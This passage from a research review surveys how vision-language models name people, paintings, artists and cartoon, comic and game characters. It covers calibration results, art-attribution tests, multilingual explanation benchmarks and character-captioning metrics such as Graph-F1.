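A model that often fails to recognise pictures could still avoid most invented names by leaving out the doubtful ones. To do so, it would need a reliable estimate of how likely each name is to be right. Zhou and colleagues tested this by asking models for their best guess on each WorldVQA question and a confidence from 0 to 100%. They sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

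ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. The error is 0 if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. They also measured the slope, which shows how much accuracy rises with confidence and is ideally 1.

| Model | Calibration error | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 0.550 |
| GPT-5.1 (closed) | 42.3% | 0.396 |
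| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 44.0% | 0.541 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with reasoning | 64.8% | 0.261 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 69.0% | 0.252 |

All the models were badly overconfident. Assuming Qwen3-VL-235B was overconfident in every group and about as accurate as in the main test, its average confidence was roughly 90%, but fewer than a quarter of its answers were right. When its confidence was ten points higher, an answer was only about 2.5 points more likely to be right. Gemini 3 Pro was at least 95% confident on more than 85% of the questions. Only GPT-5.1 made real use of low confidence values.

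How sure a model should be depends on the harm that a wrong name does. Suppose a right name is worth 1 point to the reader, a wrong one costs c points and an omitted one is worth 0. If the name has a probability p of being right, the expected value of writing it is

p − c × (1 − p)

Giving a name does more good than harm on average only if p, the probability that the name is right, is greater than c / (1 + c), where c is the harm done by a wrong name divided by the good done by a right one. The threshold is 50% if the harm and the good are equal, and 75% if the harm is three times as large. Qwen3-VL-235B's stated confidence would usually be above both thresholds, so telling it to give only names it is sure of would probably remove few of the wrong ones.

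Zhou and colleagues suspect that training data contains too few examples of uncertainty and that later training favours assertive answers, but they didn't test either idea.

The network's internal vectors may contain better information about reliability than the percentages the model writes. Ashok and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors inside one LLaVA model, and it detected with over 92% accuracy when the model would fail to recall a fact from a picture. Vo and colleagues used the vectors from before a model had written anything to predict whether it would pass their recognition check. Their predictions scored 86.7 out of 100 on average, but random predictions would have scored 74.5 because the models passed most of the checks. Neither study tested names in captions, where the classifier would have to detect that one specific name is wrong.

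### Refusals to name real people

Some models don't name real people in pictures even when they might be able to, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to privacy and safety rules. A model that named any face would let a user identify a stranger from a photograph, and Min and colleagues warn that better recognition could make this easier.

WorldVQA has 500 questions about well-known people. The ten closed models refused to answer so many of them that Zhou and colleagues left out those models' scores for this category and excluded it from every model's overall result. The open models refused less often. Kimi K2.5 scored 50.9% on these questions, Qwen3-VL-235B 26.2%, Qwen3-VL-32B 13.1% and GLM-4.6V 10.7%.

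A refusal doesn't show whether the model recognised the person. If researchers counted refusals as failures, a model that recognised everyone but followed a strict privacy rule would get the same score as one that recognised nobody. In a caption, the two models are even harder to tell apart, because both may write "a man in a dark suit".

Refusals may explain some of the names GPT-4o left out in the CAPability results, because some of the characters there are real people. Drawn characters don't raise the same privacy problem, so leaving out their names is better evidence that the model didn't recognise them or doesn't usually put names in captions. Omissions are harder to interpret in stills from live-action films, because naming the character also helps to identify the actor.

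## Titles and artists of paintings

Naming a painting raises no privacy problem, and a catalogue usually records the right answer, so paintings are a good test of whether a model can name what an image shows. In Qwen2-VL-2B's captions of famous WikiArt paintings, about 82% of the artists it named were correct, but only about 28% of the titles were. Fanelli and colleagues also traced the words of each caption to the parts of the picture they were based on, which gives some idea of why the model names artists more accurately than titles.

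### Tracing a name back to the picture

Their method, the Token Activation Map, produces a heat map of the image for each token in the caption. It relies on the way a language model chooses words. The model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and a token becomes more probable the better its vector matches the model's current internal state. To make a map for the word "rider", the method compares the stored vector for "rider", w, with the vector v(p) for each image patch p:

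R(p) = v(p) · w

A high score means that the patch points towards the word "rider".

These raw scores are unreliable because each word also depends on the words before it. If the caption has already mentioned a horse, the map for "rider" tends to spread onto the horse. The method therefore estimates the influence of the earlier words and subtracts it. It combines the earlier words' raw maps into one map, I, giving more weight to words whose text is closely related to the current word and leaving out exact repeats. The cleaned map is

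C(p) = R(p) − s × I(p)

where s controls how much to subtract. The method chooses s by least squares, which makes the remainder as small as possible overall:

s = (R · I) / (I · I)

Suppose a picture has only two patches, one with the horse and one with the rider, and "horse" is the only earlier word that matters. The map for "horse" scores 8 on the horse and 2 on the rider. The raw map for "rider" scores 7 on the horse and 6 on the rider, so it points to the wrong patch. Here s = (7 × 8 + 6 × 2) / (8² + 2²) = 68/68 = 1. The cleaned scores are 7 − 8 = −1 for the horse and 6 − 2 = 4 for the rider, so the map now points to the correct patch.

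A filter then removes isolated bright spots, and the final scores range from 0 to 1. Fanelli and colleagues averaged the maps when a name had several tokens.

An entropy score measured how widely each map spread over the canvas, from 0 if all the evidence came from one patch to 1 if it came equally from everywhere. The average was 0.953 for words for objects, 0.960 for titles, artists, dates and provenance together, and 0.965 for words for style. The differences are statistically clear but tiny, and even for object words the evidence came from most of the canvas. Still, one would expect this order if a model recognises a painter partly from the handling of the whole surface.

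Only the image's share of the evidence for an artist's name helped separate right names from wrong ones, and only weakly (AUC about 0.65). It averaged 0.93 for right artists and 0.85 for wrong ones. The spread and strength of the maps did not help.

Fanelli and colleagues found no such difference for titles. They take this as evidence that the model can recognise artists but tends to invent titles from patterns in language. Their conclusion about artists is convincing, but the one about titles seems too strong. Qwen2-VL-2B could hardly have mistaken Manet's *Luncheon on the Grass* for his *Olympia* without using the image. More likely, it recognised the painter and the kind of subject, then wrote a famous title that suited both.

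The 28% figure also depends on the judge. Fanelli and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small text-only model, to compare the names with WikiArt's record, and they do not report having people check its results. Titles are harder to compare than artists because a painting can have several. Manet's picture is also called *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*, and a judge that failed to match the two titles would count a correct one as wrong.

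*ArtSeek* (2025) includes a naming test in which the model receives a painting and the question "What painting is this, and who painted it?", and may answer "UNKNOWN". The test instructs its judge to accept translations, historical titles and variant spellings, and to reject a general description in place of a title. But the judge also counts "UNKNOWN" as wrong, so that answer gets the same score as an invented title.

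Because the paintings were the most-viewed on WikiArt, Qwen2-VL-2B would probably get fewer than 28% of its titles right on ordinary museum pictures.

### Recognising the artist of any painting

A model that can recognise an artist's style should be able to do so for paintings that are not famous. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, tested this with five open models and the closed GPT-4.1-mini, using 39,530 paintings by 128 artists, also from WikiArt.

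Each model answered two yes-or-no questions about every painting. One named the actual artist, as in "Is this a real painting from Claude Monet?", and the other named an artist chosen at random from the remaining 127. Both questions are necessary because a model that always answers yes would get the first one right for every painting.

Guessing would get half of the answers right, and Fu and colleagues rescaled the scores to allow for this:

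C = (percentage correct − 50) / 50

A perfect model scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0. A model that always outputs "yes" also averages 0, because it scores 1 on the right artists and −1 on the random ones.

Pixtral-12B, an open model from the French company Mistral, came close to this pattern. It usually accepted both the right artist and the random one. GPT-4.1-mini rejected nearly every artist. Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (11 billion) did best, scoring above 0.4 on both questions, which means they answered more than 70% of each correctly.

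Rejecting random artists 70% of the time is a weak result for a model that has to name artists. It would accept about 38 of the 127 wrong artists for a painting if asked about each one. Most random artists should also be easy to rule out, since a Japanese woodcut looks nothing like a Dutch portrait. Testing artists with similar styles would be a better guide to mistakes such as taking a Manet for a Monet, but Fu and colleagues did not do this.

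If a user asks for a description of "this Vermeer" and the picture is by Pieter de Hooch, a model that accepts any suggested painter, as Pixtral does, will probably repeat the mistake. For the same reason, asking a model "Is this by Vermeer?" is a poor way to check a caption.

Fu and colleagues also tested the models on imitations. GPT-4.1-mini described each painting, and three image generators used the description to make a new picture in the style of the same artist. The correct answer to both questions was therefore always no. With pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the models accepted the imitated artist more often than a random one, evidently because of the style. They rejected most pictures from the other two generators, FLUX.1-dev and F-Lite. GPT-4.1-mini scored best on these imitations, but any model that answers no to almost every question would score well on them.

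Human experts make mistakes about style too. Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Vermeer, praised a forgery by Han van Meegeren as genuine. Since 1968 the Rembrandt Research Project has removed many paintings from Rembrandt's accepted work and restored others. When a model names the wrong artist, it may therefore sometimes be repeating an attribution that scholars once accepted and that still appears in old books and on web pages. Outdated attributions can't explain many of the errors in these tests, but they would matter more for old masters with large workshops.

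### Famous painters and famous paintings

Some of the most famous painters scored among the lowest when Fu and colleagues ranked the 128 artists by the average score of the six models. Van Gogh came 123rd, Manet 125th, Salvador Dalí 127th and M. C. Escher last, with a score of almost 0. The top three were Utagawa Kuniyoshi, Lucas Cranach the Elder and Fra Angelico. None of the models classified Leonardo's *Mona Lisa* or Klimt's *The Kiss* as authentic.

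The result for the *Mona Lisa* is questionable, because Qwen2-VL-2B, which is smaller than any of these models, named both the painting and its artist without being asked. The problem is probably the word "real" in the question. It makes the question sound like one about forgery, and the picture the model receives is a digital copy. The most famous paintings also have the most copies, posters and parodies, so the word could lower the scores of famous artists most. Asking "Who painted this?" would avoid the problem, and Fu and colleagues suggest open questions as a next step.

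Van Gogh may also rank low because WikiArt has hundreds of his works, including dark early pictures that look little like *The Starry Night*. A model that learned his style mostly from a few famous paintings could easily reject the others. Stable Diffusion showed a similar bias when it imitated him, adding the swirls of *The Starry Night* to skies that had none in the original.

Fu and colleagues did not calculate a correlation between fame and score, and the ranking does not suggest a strong one in either direction. Renoir and Hokusai are in the top 25, and Monet is exactly in the middle.

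Models do seem to get titles right more often when the individual work is famous. Hayashi, Sakai and colleagues, in *Towards Artwork Explanation in Large-scale Vision Language Models* (2024), asked models for the titles of 963 artworks that have articles in the English Wikipedia. They estimated each work's fame from measures such as page views, links and the number of languages with an article. The works that the best models titled correctly were disproportionately the more famous ones. This fits WorldVQA, where models did worse on rare names.

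The closed GPT-4 Vision gave the exact title for 8.97% of the works, or about 86 of them, and the LLaVA-NeXT models gave none. Exact matching is too strict, since it rejects a title with a missing "The", but the researchers' partial-match measure is too lenient. LLaVA-1.5 scored 0% for exact titles and 40.3% for partial ones, presumably because the partial measure gives credit for scattered letters or words that any two titles might share. These models are now outdated, but the same difficulty applies to any automatic check of titles.

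### Choosing an answer and producing one

The writer of a caption has to produce the name, while a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question already contains it. Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026), in *EduArt*, compared seven question formats, including multiple choice, filling in blanks, placing words in a text and finding the wrong words in a passage. They used 871 exercises that people had written for students. Of these, 668 came from an Italian publisher and covered Renaissance painting, and 203 came from the American Advanced Placement exams in art history.

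The 12 models averaged about 84% on multiple-choice questions with one right answer, 57% on filling in blanks without a word list, and 23% on finding errors. The table shows the three open models, with two closed ones for comparison.

| Model | Multiple choice | Average of all seven formats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 88.6% | 64.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.6% | 58.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 28.6% | 29.1% |
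| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 94.6% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 95.7% | 82.8% |

The drop can be much larger in a single format. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.9% on filling in blanks without a list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% on multiple choice but 6.2% on finding errors.

Spinaci and colleagues conclude that knowing art history and using that knowledge are separate abilities. This is plausible and fits CAPability's finding that models leave out names they can give when asked. But part of the gap probably comes from the format and grading of the questions. If the main difficulty were producing a word from memory, a list of possible words should help a lot, but the models averaged about 55% on blanks with a list, slightly less than on blanks without one. Grading differences could account for some of this, since one kind of blank required an exact match and the other allowed small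 differences in spelling.

When Spinaci and colleagues also asked for a few sentences of explanation with each answer, one model's score on blanks with a list fell by 35.0 percentage points and another's rose by 40.9. The request can't have changed the models' knowledge of art that much, so some of them were probably struggling with the required answer format.

About half of the questions in EduArt have no picture, so it is partly a test of the language model alone. After allowing for format, language and model, Spinaci and colleagues found that a picture lowered the odds of a right answer by about 23%. The pictures averaged only about 470 by 463 pixels, which may have hidden details. In the unadjusted scores, 11 of the 12 models did better on questions with pictures, but those questions were more often in easier formats.

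Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8% on EduArt's error-finding exercises, but most of the other models did badly. This matters for anyone who wants a model to proofread captions, because the model would have to notice a wrong painter or saint in an otherwise reasonable text. The instructions also required an answer to every question, so the results don't show how often a model would leave out a doubtful name.

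### What changes when the title is supplied

A museum or picture library often knows the title of a painting and only needs a description. Hayashi and colleagues tested how much the title helps by asking models to explain an aspect of an artwork, such as its history, with and without the title in the prompt. They built the test from about 10,000 Wikipedia articles. For each article, they collected the linked names and terms and counted how many appeared in the model's explanation. They excluded the title from this count so that a model couldn't score by repeating it.

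These are the shares of the linked terms that appeared word for word, for artworks outside the training set:

| Model | With title | Without title |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (7 billion) | 9.0% | 1.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (34 billion) | 18.5% | 3.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 17.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, fine-tuned | 19.7% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4 Vision (closed) | 28.4% | 11.6% |

Without the title, most models lost more than half of the relevant terms, and the LLaVA-NeXT models lost about four fifths. The models saw the same image with and without the title, so they must have known many facts about the works that they could not recall from the image alone. Venhoff and colleagues, among others, later found the same kind of gap with single questions.

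BERTScore, which compares the general meaning of two texts, barely reflected the loss, and GPT-4 Vision's score fell only from 83.3 to 81.9. An explanation of the wrong painting can read much like an explanation of the right one, since both mention brushwork, patrons and museums.

Models given a painting's title sometimes gained little from also receiving the picture. Vicuna-13B, the text-only language model inside one version of LLaVA-NeXT, included 19.4% of the terms when it received only the title. That version of LLaVA-NeXT included 11.5% when it received both the title and the picture. Hayashi and colleagues suspect that the training that connects a language model to images damages some of the model's knowledge. Qwen, however, did better with vision than without it.

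Fine-tuning on the Wikipedia texts raised Qwen-VL-Chat's score without titles from 7.5% to 12.9%. Hayashi and colleagues also tested the model on artworks whose pictures, but not the relevant texts, were in the fine-tuning data. It scored 12.4% on these, no better than on pictures it had never received. The model may therefore have learned mainly to imitate Wikipedia's writing about art, rather than to recognise more paintings. The researchers did not remove general terms such as "artwork" from the lists, so a model could gain points without identifying anything.

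Invented names also don't affect the count. A second score, which penalises names that don't belong, fell just as sharply for GPT-4 Vision, from 31.6 to 12.3. Supplying the title therefore seems to improve the names overall, not just increase their number.

### Other languages

A painting's title can be completely different in another language. The *Mona Lisa* is *La Gioconda* in Spanish, so a Spanish caption that says "Mona Lisa" uses the English title instead of the usual Spanish one. Someone who grades captions against a list of English titles could wrongly reject *La Gioconda*.

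Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cross-Lingual Explanation of Artwork in Large-scale Vision Language Models*, extended the Wikipedia test to ten languages. They used each language's existing Wikipedia articles rather than translations of the English ones. The prompts included the title, so the test measured what the models wrote about a work that had already been identified for them.

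LLaVA-NeXT included 26.5% of the linked terms and Qwen-VL 21.1% when both the prompt and the answer were in English. The next table gives their scores for answers in seven other languages, with prompts either in English or in the language of the answer.

| Language of answer | LLaVA-NeXT, English prompt | LLaVA-NeXT, same-language prompt | Qwen-VL, English prompt | Qwen-VL, same-language prompt |
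|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.0% | 24.4% | 12.1% | 19.4% |
| German | 14.0% | 17.5% | 10.6% | 15.1% |
| Italian | 8.5% | 10.3% | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| Japanese | 8.7% | 13.4% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| Russian | 10.3% | 14.4% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Spanish | 0.0% | 17.3% | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| Swedish | 15.0% | 27.5% | 10.4% | 24.0% |

Most of these scores are lower than the English ones, though Swedish is a partial exception. LLaVA-NeXT included slightly more of the linked terms in Swedish than in English, but did worse on the score that also penalises names that don't belong. Comparing languages is risky because a short Swedish article and a long English one contain different terms. The test also had only 28 artworks with articles in all ten languages. On a larger set of 306 works in five languages, scores were again higher in English.

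Comparing the two prompts within the same language is safer, since the articles and terms are identical. In every row, the models did better when the prompt was in the language of the answer. Someone who wants a French description of a painting should therefore probably ask for it in French, at least with models of this generation.

Fine-tuning on English texts alone often lowered scores in the other languages. With Japanese prompts and answers, Qwen-VL's score fell from 10.9% to 0.9%. It fell from 15.1% to 7.7% in German, but rose from 19.4% to 24.2% in French. Its English score hardly changed. A museum that fine-tuned a model on its English catalogue could easily make its captions for foreign visitors worse.

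These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have had much more training in languages other than English. In 2026, EduArt still found that the odds of a right answer in Italian were a little under half of those in English, after adjusting for question format and model. However, the Italian and English questions came from different exams, which may explain some of the difference.

### Subjects and symbols

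A caption can give the right title and artist but still misidentify the people in the painting or miss the meaning of an object. The art historian Erwin Panofsky divided interpretation into levels. A viewer first recognises a woman holding a baby, then identifies them as the Virgin Mary and the infant Jesus, and may then consider what the picture meant to the people who made and used it. A caption such as "a woman holding a baby" stops at the first level.

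Some tests of art knowledge also use generic words for the people in paintings. Alfarano, Venturoli and Negueruela del Castillo, in *VQArt-Bench* (2025), criticise AQUA, an older set of questions that a program generated from captions. One question calls the Madonna a "woman". Another asks about an animal on a shirt, although the painting contains no such thing. "Human" and "person" alone make up more than 30% of the correct answers in AQUA's test set, so a model could do fairly well without naming anyone.

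For their own test, Alfarano and colleagues used long Wikipedia articles about artworks. A language model removed everything that didn't describe the picture, such as the artist's biography. Further models then chose topics, wrote open questions, turned them into multiple-choice questions with plausible wrong answers, and rejected the bad ones. Experts checked a quarter of the questions and found more than 98% of them factually sound. The final set has 14,463 questions in seven categories. These are the percentages of right answers in three of them:

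| Model | Identifying a figure or object | Counting | Reasoning about the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 72% | 64% | 83% |
| Pixtral 12B | 63% | 57% | 81% |
| Aria | 60% | 54% | 77% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 48% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 54% | 39% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 (closed) | 74% | 66% | 80% |

Guessing among four options would get about 25% right. Most models did worst at counting and best at reasoning, which includes working out a figure's intentions or the cause of an event. A person would normally find counting easier. Alfarano and colleagues suggest that reasoning questions depend less on particular details and that the counting questions have more tempting wrong answers.

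The reasoning scores may be high because some questions can be answered without seeing the painting. For example, a question about why a saint is kneeling may have only one sensible answer, whatever the picture shows. GLM-5.2 did well on art questions without being shown the pictures, but Alfarano and colleagues report no such test for their questions, so it is unclear how much of the 83% score reflects understanding of the painting.

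The scores for Gemma 3 are also odd. The 12-billion-parameter version was one of the two best at recognising artists in the study by Fu and colleagues, but it got only 42% of the identification questions right here. These results could both be correct, since recognising a style and reading a scene are different skills. But even the 27-billion-parameter version scored below the much older LLaVA-NeXT overall, so there may be a problem with the set-up or the form of the answers.

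VQArt-Bench has no separate score for symbols, and a model that gets a symbol wrong may lose points under either identification or reasoning. Fanelli and colleagues collected 1,000 captions from a small model. The captions mention objects 6,241 times but name religious, mythological or historical figures only 197 times. Many of the paintings are landscapes or portraits with no such figure, so these counts don't show how often the model failed to name a figure that was there. The researchers also did not check whether the 197 names were right.

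In a painting that includes the Virgin Mary, the activation map for her name covered several figures instead of just one, so the model may have named her correctly without locating her among them. If the caption also described her robe or gesture, it could attach her name to the wrong person. An attribute, such as the keys that helped a model identify Saint Peter, can prevent this mistake, but only if the model detects it and connects it with the right figure.

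## Cartoon, comic and game characters

Cartoon characters are usually recognisable from a few fixed attributes. Conan Edogawa, the boy detective of the manga *Detective Conan*, has large glasses and a red bow tie, and Monkey D. Luffy, the young pirate of *One Piece*, has a straw hat. In an example from *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026), a vision-language model identified a picture of Conan as Luffy. It gave the right name when the researchers changed how it used its attention to the image, so the model could link the picture to Conan but had favoured another famous manga boy. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

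Drawn characters vary far more than human faces. Pixar's films alone include cars, fish, blobs and skeletons, while face-recognition software relies on finding eyes, a nose and a mouth in the usual places (Gui, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Character-Centric Understanding of Animated Movies*). Other characters look almost identical, such as the Minions or the mammoths Manny and Ellie in *Ice Age*. The same character can also change clothes, be drawn by different artists or appear as only a few lines in the background. People who are new to comics may mistake two drawings of one character for two similar-looking characters (Feng, Hayashi and Kamigaito, 2026, *Where They Appear Tells Who They Are*).

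Tests of drawn characters measure different abilities. The character scores in CAPability and the entertainment scores in WorldVQA measure knowledge from outside the picture, which a model needs to name Donald Duck. Following an unnamed boy through a comic takes no outside knowledge, but the model must recognize him from one panel to the next. Describing a new character's costume requires neither ability, so a high score for describing costumes is weak evidence that a model can name characters.

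### Comic pages for blind readers

To follow a comic, a blind reader needs a narration of the whole page, including who speaks each line. *Semantic Similarity is a Spurious Measure of Comic Understanding* (Driggers-Ellis, Tibrewal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open models could write one. The team collected 158 pages of old American comics from Comic Book Plus, a public-domain comics website. One team member wrote a reference narration of each page and another reviewed it. The experiment used 149 of the pages because Qwen2.5-VL had trouble reading the rest.

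The researchers gave each page to six models, whose language parts had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and asked them to narrate it in under 400 words and quote all the text. They then read the narrations of every fifth page, 31 in all, and recorded four types of error: quoting text that isn't on the page, giving a line to the wrong speaker, misdescribing objects or scenery, and misdescribing characters.

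On one page, a muscular man in swim trunks catches Herbert fitting a tube back into a tire and calls him a thief. Herbert protests that he only borrowed it to save a woman's life. The man tells him to borrow another to save his own, and hurls him into the sea. Here is a made-up caption of this page with one error of each type:

"On a busy street, a policeman catches Herbert fitting a tube into a tire. 'You little runt!' shouts Herbert. 'I'm calling the sheriff!' says the policeman, and he hurls Herbert into the sea."

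The scene is by the sea, not on a street, and the man is not a policeman. He, not Herbert, shouts "you little runt", and nobody mentions a sheriff. A sighted reader would notice these errors at a glance, but a blind reader would have no reason to doubt the caption.

The name "Herbert" does not appear in the reference's dialogue, so whoever wrote the reference probably knew it from a title or another page. A model that received only this page might have had no way to learn it. The study has no separate count of wrong or missing names, and its "character description" category includes failures to recognise a character.

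The table gives the number of pages out of 31 with each type of error, along with each model's average similarity to the references:

| Model | Text not there | Wrong speaker | Objects or scenery | Characters | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 0.85 |
| Idefics3 | 10 | 21 | 18 | 9 | 0.85 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 13 | 0.84 |
| CogVLM | 5 | 6 | 20 | 14 | 0.84 |
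| MiniCPM-V | 5 | 0 | 31 | 31 | 0.78 |
| InstructBLIP | – | – | – | – | 0.72 |

Even Qwen2.5-VL, the best of the six models overall, misdescribed a character on almost half of the pages. The low counts of dialogue errors are misleading because most of the models rarely quoted dialogue. MiniCPM-V, for example, never gave a line to the wrong speaker because it never transcribed any lines.

The sample is small, so a gap of five pages between two models could easily be due to chance. The same team also chose the comics, wrote the references and judged the answers, and no blind readers took part. The models are a few years old, and larger, newer ones would probably do better.

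### Why similarity to a reference failed

To compute the similarity, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to turn the whole narration into one vector of 768 numbers and the reference into another. They then took the cosine between the two. A second score, KL divergence, turns each vector into positive numbers that add up to 1, P for the model's text and Q for the reference, and compares them:

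KL = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

It is 0 when the two sets are identical. The formula is meant for probabilities, but these numbers are not probabilities, so a given value is hard to interpret.

InstructBLIP repeated the prompt and added one sentence about the page, yet its cosine similarity was 0.72. MiniCPM-V wrote fluent stories unrelated to the page and scored 0.78, only 0.07 below the best model. The researchers conclude that these scores are unsuitable for judging comic narrations.

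The scores are of some use, since they put the two worst models last, but they barely separate an almost worthless answer from a fairly good one. This may be partly because BERT vectors often point in similar directions even for unrelated texts. Comparing each narration with the reference for a different page would have been a simple check. If those mismatched pairs also scored about 0.75, a score of 0.78 would not show that a narration fits its page.

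As with CLIPScore, a single vector for a whole text usually changes little when a few words change. If a long narration had Herbert accuse the man of stealing the tire, when the man actually accused Herbert, the score would probably fall only slightly.

### Describing game characters

*G-Cap* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from CaptionQA, introduces a much more detailed measure for video-game characters. Its test set, GC-Bench, has 186 pictures from 20 games, including *League of Legends*, *Genshin Impact* and *Cyberpunk 2077*. GPT-5 drafted a caption for each picture, and annotators corrected it, looking up the proper terms for unusual garments. An image generator then drew a new picture from the corrected caption. The annotators compared the new picture with the original to find what the caption had missed, and repeated the process three to five times. The finished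 captions average about 290 words.

Their score, Graph-F1, compares a model's caption with the human one item by item. First, GPT-5 breaks each caption into three-part statements, such as "robe – has colour – white" or "robe – partly covers – right leg". All the statements about the robe form one group, the statements about the belt another, and so on. For each group in the model's caption, the program finds the most similar item in the human caption and gives the match a similarity S. Another language model then scores how well the human caption supports everything in the group, which gives a second number, R. Precision is the average of the products over the n groups in the model's caption:

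precision = (1/n) × Σ (S × R)

Recall works the other way round. For each of the m groups in the human caption, the program finds the closest group in the model's caption and scores how fully it covers the details:

recall = (1/m) × Σ (S × R)

Graph-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose the human caption describes a dress, a belt, boots and a cape, and the model's caption covers only the dress and the belt. Both items match perfectly, so S is 1 for each. The model adds an unsupported detail about the dress, so R is 0.2 for the dress and 0.9 for the belt, and precision is (0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55. For recall, the dress and belt score 0.9 each and the boots and cape score 0, so recall is 1.8 / 4 = 0.45. Graph-F1 is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / (0.55 + 0.45), or about 0.50.

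These are the percentages for some of the models, with the average length of their captions:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Graph-F1 | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 37.7 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 172 |
| Keye-VL-1.5-8B | 41.1 | 18.8 | 25.2 | 289 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.3 | 19.4 | 26.1 | 139 |
| GLM-4.5V | 42.9 | 21.2 | 27.7 | 177 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.7 | 23.3 | 28.8 | 326 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.5 | 23.8 | 29.9 | 219 |
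| GPT-5 mini (closed) | 41.1 | 24.6 | 30.2 | 274 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 44.7 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 208 |

The precision scores are useful for comparing models, but not as error rates. Under the check's instructions, any added detail fails, so "dark blue shirt" is marked wrong if the human caption has only "blue shirt", even when the shirt is dark blue. One such detail can make the whole group fail. A precision of 42% therefore doesn't mean that 58% of the caption is false.

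Every closed model scored higher than every open one, a gap that Yang and colleagues describe as notable. But Qwen3-VL-235B was only 0.2 points behind GPT-5 mini, about as much as scores vary between repeated runs of the evaluation. The weaker open models trailed mainly in recall. Qwen3-VL-8B had higher precision than the closed GPT-5.1 (42.3% against 40.5%), so missing details were a bigger problem in its captions than false ones.

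Fine-tuning also mainly improved recall. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on about 148,000 captioned pictures raised recall from 19.4% to 25.3% and precision by less than one percentage point. Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned just over half of the pictures, and the rest were generated pictures of randomly combined outfits. Training on the generated pictures alone hardly helped this model and made the 32-billion-parameter version worse.

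They also suggest that models struggle with heavily stylised designs, but their results don't quite fit. GPT-5.1 scored 39.4% on chibi characters, which are heavily stylised, with huge heads and tiny bodies, but only 31.9% on realistic ones. Science-fiction characters were hardest for most models, including GPT-5.1, which scored 26.3%. Complicated layers of clothing may matter more than drawing style.

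Graph-F1 matches human judgment fairly well. Annotators compared two models' captions for each of 100 pictures, and Graph-F1 gave their preferred caption the higher score in 79% of cases. The agreement rate was 60% for GPT-5 as a judge and 57% for BERTScore. With only 100 pairs, 57% is hardly distinguishable from chance, which supports the conclusion of the comics study.

GC-Bench tests descriptions of a character's appearance. The prompt requests the character's gender, style, body parts and clothing, but not the name. One human caption describes a bearded man in a blue turban with a feather fan and a yin-yang shoulder plate. This sounds a lot like Zhuge Liang, a third-century Chinese strategist traditionally shown with such a fan, but the caption calls him only a "male character". A model would gain nothing by naming him correctly, and might lose precision because the name isn't in the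 human caption.

### Following a character through a manga

A model can follow a character without knowing the character's name. Feng and colleagues tested programs that group every drawing of a person in a manga volume by character, without being told how many characters there are. They used Manga109, a collection of Japanese comics in which people have marked and identified the characters. They trained on 83 volumes, chose settings on 10 and tested on 11.

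Their measure is adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 if the groups match the characters perfectly and about 0 if the grouping is no better than chance. Grouping by looks alone, with an encoder trained on manga, scored 0.631. In one test volume, this method merged three pairs of similar-looking characters.

The researchers improved on it by also using the position of each drawing in the book. Their program starts with every drawing in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the two groups, A and B, with the highest score:

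s(A, B) = V(A, B) + α C(A, B) + γ Q(A, B)

V is the average visual similarity, adjusted for how many pages apart the drawings are. C is high if the two groups appear in the same parts of the book, because a character on one page is likely to be on the next. Q counts how often members of both groups share a panel. Two figures in one panel are usually different people, so training can make γ negative, which makes a shared panel count against a merge. After each merge, the program recalculates where the new group appears, and it stops when no score exceeds a threshold.

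This raised the AMI to 0.699. For example, a figure on pages 63–64 of the manga *ARMS* looks very much like an earlier character, but that character rarely appears in this part of the book, and the program correctly treats them as different characters.

Grouping by looks scored only 0.263 with vectors from CLIP and 0.142 with those from DINOv2, another general-purpose encoder. This matters for captions because many vision-language models use CLIP or something similar, so some of the difference between two manga characters may be lost before reaching the language model. The loss may be smaller in a captioning model, which receives a vector for every patch of the image, whereas this experiment reduced each figure to a single vector. The program also started from figures that people had outlined, and finding them automatically would add errors.

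*Re:Cognize* (2026) tests character recognition in reading order, so a program can't use later pages to identify a character on an early one. It covers nearly 44,000 cropped drawings from 51 manga series and volumes. Programs that started with one labelled picture per character did as well as those given a full set in advance. Adding new pictures to the right character as the story went on was harder. A wrong addition is particularly harmful because the program may use it to judge the next drawing.

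Neither study produces names for the characters. Once a program has correctly grouped the drawings by character, one name found anywhere in the book, for example in a speech bubble, would be enough to label every drawing in a group, but a wrong name would also be applied to the whole group.

### Animated films and a prepared cast

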